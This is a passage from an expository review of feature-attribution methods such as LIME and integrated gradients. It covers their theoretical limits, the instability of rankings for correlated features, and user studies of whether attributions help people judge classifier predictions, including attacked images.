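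LIME is not complete in general either, and its results depend on how it alters the input. In these experiments, it added small random noise to the features, so it measured the model's behaviour close to the input. The usual version for text and images switches features off instead. If that version replaced the feature in the example with 0, it would give the feature a weight of 1 in both models and, like integrated gradients, fail to distinguish them.

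### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the score by at least ε. If the score cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature, it cannot hide such a change in an extremely narrow interval. The researchers propose trying n random values. Their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

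1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, for example, 22 runs are enough to detect an effect about 90% of the time.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. The researchers give an example with ten features that takes about 20,000 runs. The computation is feasible for a small group of suspicious features but not for every combination of pixels in an image.

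After an attack, completeness helps divide the change in score between the two inputs among the features, but it does not show what a smaller or larger change would have done. Suppose an attacker raises the curved model's feature from 0 to 1. With the original input as the baseline, the feature's contribution is correctly 1, but stopping at 0.75 would have raised the score by 1.125. A defender who assumed from the contribution that smaller changes were less dangerous would be wrong. To see the effect of smaller changes, the defender has to run the classifier at several intermediate values.

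A feature that the attacker left unchanged has a contribution of zero even if the model is sensitive to it. To find out what the attacker could try next, an analyst has to change such features and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Ranking correlated features

A different problem arises when an analyst wants to generalise from one trained model to others like it. If two features carry nearly the same information, training may lead one model to rely mainly on the first and another to rely mainly on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved in May 2026 that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

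- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides the order of every pair, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking must put the same one higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

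Caraker and colleagues show that the assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure treats them the same way, and the trained models do not weight them equally. Swapping the roles of the two features then gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Correlation alone is not always enough, because one of two correlated features may predict the label much better, and retrained models may then agree on the order.

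The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They suggest averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 independently trained models, which reduced reversals to less than 1%. Interchangeable features then get nearly equal values and are treated as tied, so the ranking is no longer complete.

The theorem concerns the overall importance of features across a dataset, so it does not undermine an explanation of one attack on one model. That model's decision depends on its features in a definite way, whatever another model would have done. But the theorem does limit broader conclusions. One malware detector may rely mainly on one of two correlated file properties, while another trained on the same data relies mainly on the other. Removing the first property and retraining may therefore just shift the weakness to the second. A defender should test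 a proposed repair by retraining the detector several times and attacking each version through both properties.

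## Whether attributions help people judge predictions

An attribution helps an investigation only if the people who read it reach better conclusions than they would without it. Automatic tests of faithfulness can't show this because they don't involve people. In experiments, attributions have helped people find an obvious flaw in a classifier and predict what a classifier will do. But when people already see the classifier's prediction, an attribution usually does little to make their own decisions more accurate.

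### LIME's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people, two of which used the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original test posts but better on the separate web pages, so anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the worse classifier.

In one experiment, crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker looked at six documents, with up to six important words for each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. A hundred workers did this for each type of explanation. They were generally good at picking the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words one by one, and better when submodular pick selected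 the documents.

Other workers improved the worse classifier by choosing words to remove. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person. Five more people then reviewed each of the ten new classifiers in the same way, and another five reviewed each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. The three rounds leading to each final classifier took less than 11 minutes of work on average.

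The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

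These designs favoured LIME. Header words and snow are easy to recognise as irrelevant once an explanation highlights them. The husky study had few participants and no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow because they looked at the photographs a second time. It also didn't test whether LIME would have made students distrust a good classifier. The experiments with crowd workers had no group that worked without explanations.

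### Flaws that people did not know to look for

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some classifiers were sound, and others had learned to rely on an artificial signal in the training photographs. The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about such signals.

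Participants who saw only the predictions gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a median of 3, with or without the warning. The maps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the flawed classifiers. The only group that rejected them, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen a different type of explanation, which measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept that the user names in advance.

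The participants did not see integrated gradients maps, but Adebayo and colleagues automatically scored each map's similarity to an ideal one that gives all the credit to a text tag added to the image. A score of 1 means the two are identical. For dog photographs, the maps scored 0.79 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. For X-rays of hands, the difference was larger, with scores of 0.67 and 0.46. A person who sees the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that the classifier relies on it when it does not.

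*Feature salience* (2026) found the same problem with watermarks. All the attribution methods it tested gave watermarks high importance, whether or not the model had learned to use them. Most of the maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector or the brightness of the image itself. A map that highlights snow therefore does not by itself show that a classifier relies on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had better evidence, because their classifier's predictions followed the presence of snow in 60 further photographs, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

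*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown flaws. But its evidence comes from an automatic measure, so it does not show that people would notice those flaws.

### When people already see the prediction

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a neural network's estimate. Some of these groups also saw a map, either a real integrated gradients map, a map from a flawed network that had learned to use the background, or random blobs away from the face. The estimates all came from the same good network, so the groups that saw maps differed only in the quality of the explanation.

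| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and real map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and map from the flawed network | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 |
| Estimate from a network presented as "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's estimate reduced participants' error, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Participants did as well when the network was given a name and a picture as when its estimate was explained. The study could reliably detect only differences of about a year or more, so it does not rule out a smaller benefit. The maps also showed only the size of each pixel's contribution, not whether it raised or lowered the estimated age, which limited what participants could learn from them.

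Random maps also did not significantly reduce participants' reliance on the estimate. Participants still rated them 4.71 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, compared with 5.37 for the real maps. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) also used a placebo explanation as a control, and found that attributions had little benefit and sometimes led to worse decisions.

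Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and most people also saw one other aid. The researchers had planned to include integrated gradients but dropped it after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful. They kept two methods that produce smoother maps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. For unaltered photographs, the results were:

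| Aid shown with the confidence score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dog breeds: right labels accepted | Dog breeds: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
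| Three similar training photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

With either attribution method, people accepted more of the network's correct labels but did not reject more of its wrong ones. The map of the most prominent object came from a separate program that did not use the network's decision, yet on ImageNet people's overall accuracy with it was almost the same as with the attribution maps.

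The similar training photographs helped most on ImageNet. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with tables and text in which examples also improved people's accuracy, while highlighted features did not. But the results for dog breeds show that examples are not always better.

### Recent studies and a meta-analysis

The most comprehensive estimate comes from a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with AI predictions and explanations than with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than with predictions alone (7,706 participants). An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

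The improvement over predictions alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, and Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The effect varied more with study quality. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Studies of doctors have found small or mixed effects. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. When the explanations prompted them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer benefit. Among 76 dermatologists, explanations raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%,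 although 20 of them did worse.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual puzzles and again found that most of the benefit came from the prediction. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answer. Adding heatmaps, written explanations or the AI's probabilities made no detectable difference. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations written by a language model.

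Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in a study of Shapley values covering 3,735 cases in which people worked with an AI. An analyst's impression that a map was helpful is therefore weak evidence that it was. The study also found that common automatic measures of explanation quality poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt.

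### Why attributions help with some tasks

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. In Chu and colleagues' study, for example, participants had to judge the age of a face, and most people already know that wrinkles are a sign of age. The husky study asked students about the classifier, and LIME showed them which part of the photograph mattered to it, which they could not tell from the photograph alone.

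In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), participants read a passage and a question and predicted which answer a model would give. One model followed a simple rule that often led to wrong answers. Without highlighted words, people kept expecting the correct answer and never worked out the rule, even though they saw the model's real answer after each guess. With words highlighted by integrated gradients or plain gradients, people's predictions improved after about 15 examples.

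Attributions that contain information people lack can also help them judge the input itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with text. Few people know which words are typical of a fake review, and explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can already recognise a positive review, and the explanations contained little useful new information.

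Even when the task is to judge the model, attributions may not help if people can't tell whether the highlighted feature is a legitimate reason for the decision. Participants in the dog breed study had to judge a classifier, as the students in the husky study did, but SmoothGrad did not lead them to reject flawed classifiers. A word like "Posting" is easier to assess than a diffuse map of a dog. These results come from different studies, so other differences may also have contributed.

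### Experiments with attacked inputs

Nguyen and colleagues also included 150 attacked images in each part of their study, without telling participants which ones had been attacked. On ImageNet, people who saw similar training photographs rejected the wrong label 75% of the time, about 4 percentage points more often than people who saw only the confidence score. Attribution maps were at least as useful as the confidence score alone. But for attacked photographs of dogs, both the maps and the similar photographs tended to make people accept the wrong breed, and people did best with the confidence score alone.

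This experiment tested whether people noticed a wrong label. Someone who recognises the object in a photograph can reject the label without suspecting that anyone has altered the image, so the experiment did not test whether people noticed an attack.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed crowd workers photographs altered by an adversarial attack and asked whether the network's new label was relevant. Workers agreed with 22% of the labels when they saw the whole photograph and 31% when they saw only the eight patches that LIME rated highest. Some of this agreement was reasonable, because the photograph did contain the object named. In other cases, removing the surroundings made a wrong label look plausible. Stock and Cisse regard the higher agreement as a benefit, since it makes the error less jarring for users. For an analyst it is a risk, because the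 explanation can hide an attack by making it look like an understandable mistake.

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reports that saliency maps also helped people predict a classifier's mistakes. The maps were more useful for "natural adversarial images" than for ordinary misclassified ones. Natural adversarial images are unmodified photographs that classifiers often misclassify, so the result does not show that the maps would help with deliberate attacks.

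No published experiment appears to have tested whether LIME or integrated gradients helps people recognise that an input has been attacked, or find the change that fooled the classifier. In a survey reported in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), people without attributions did little better than chance at identifying images altered by ordinary attacks. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) describes a prototype that shows GradCAM maps to people looking for attacked images, but leaves open whether better explanations improve their performance.

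Researchers could test whether attributions help people judge predictions by giving analysts a mix of clean inputs and attacked inputs whose decisive changes the researchers already know. Some analysts would see real attributions, some random maps and some no map. Another group could undo suspicious changes and rerun the classifier, which would show whether attributions add anything to that simpler check.
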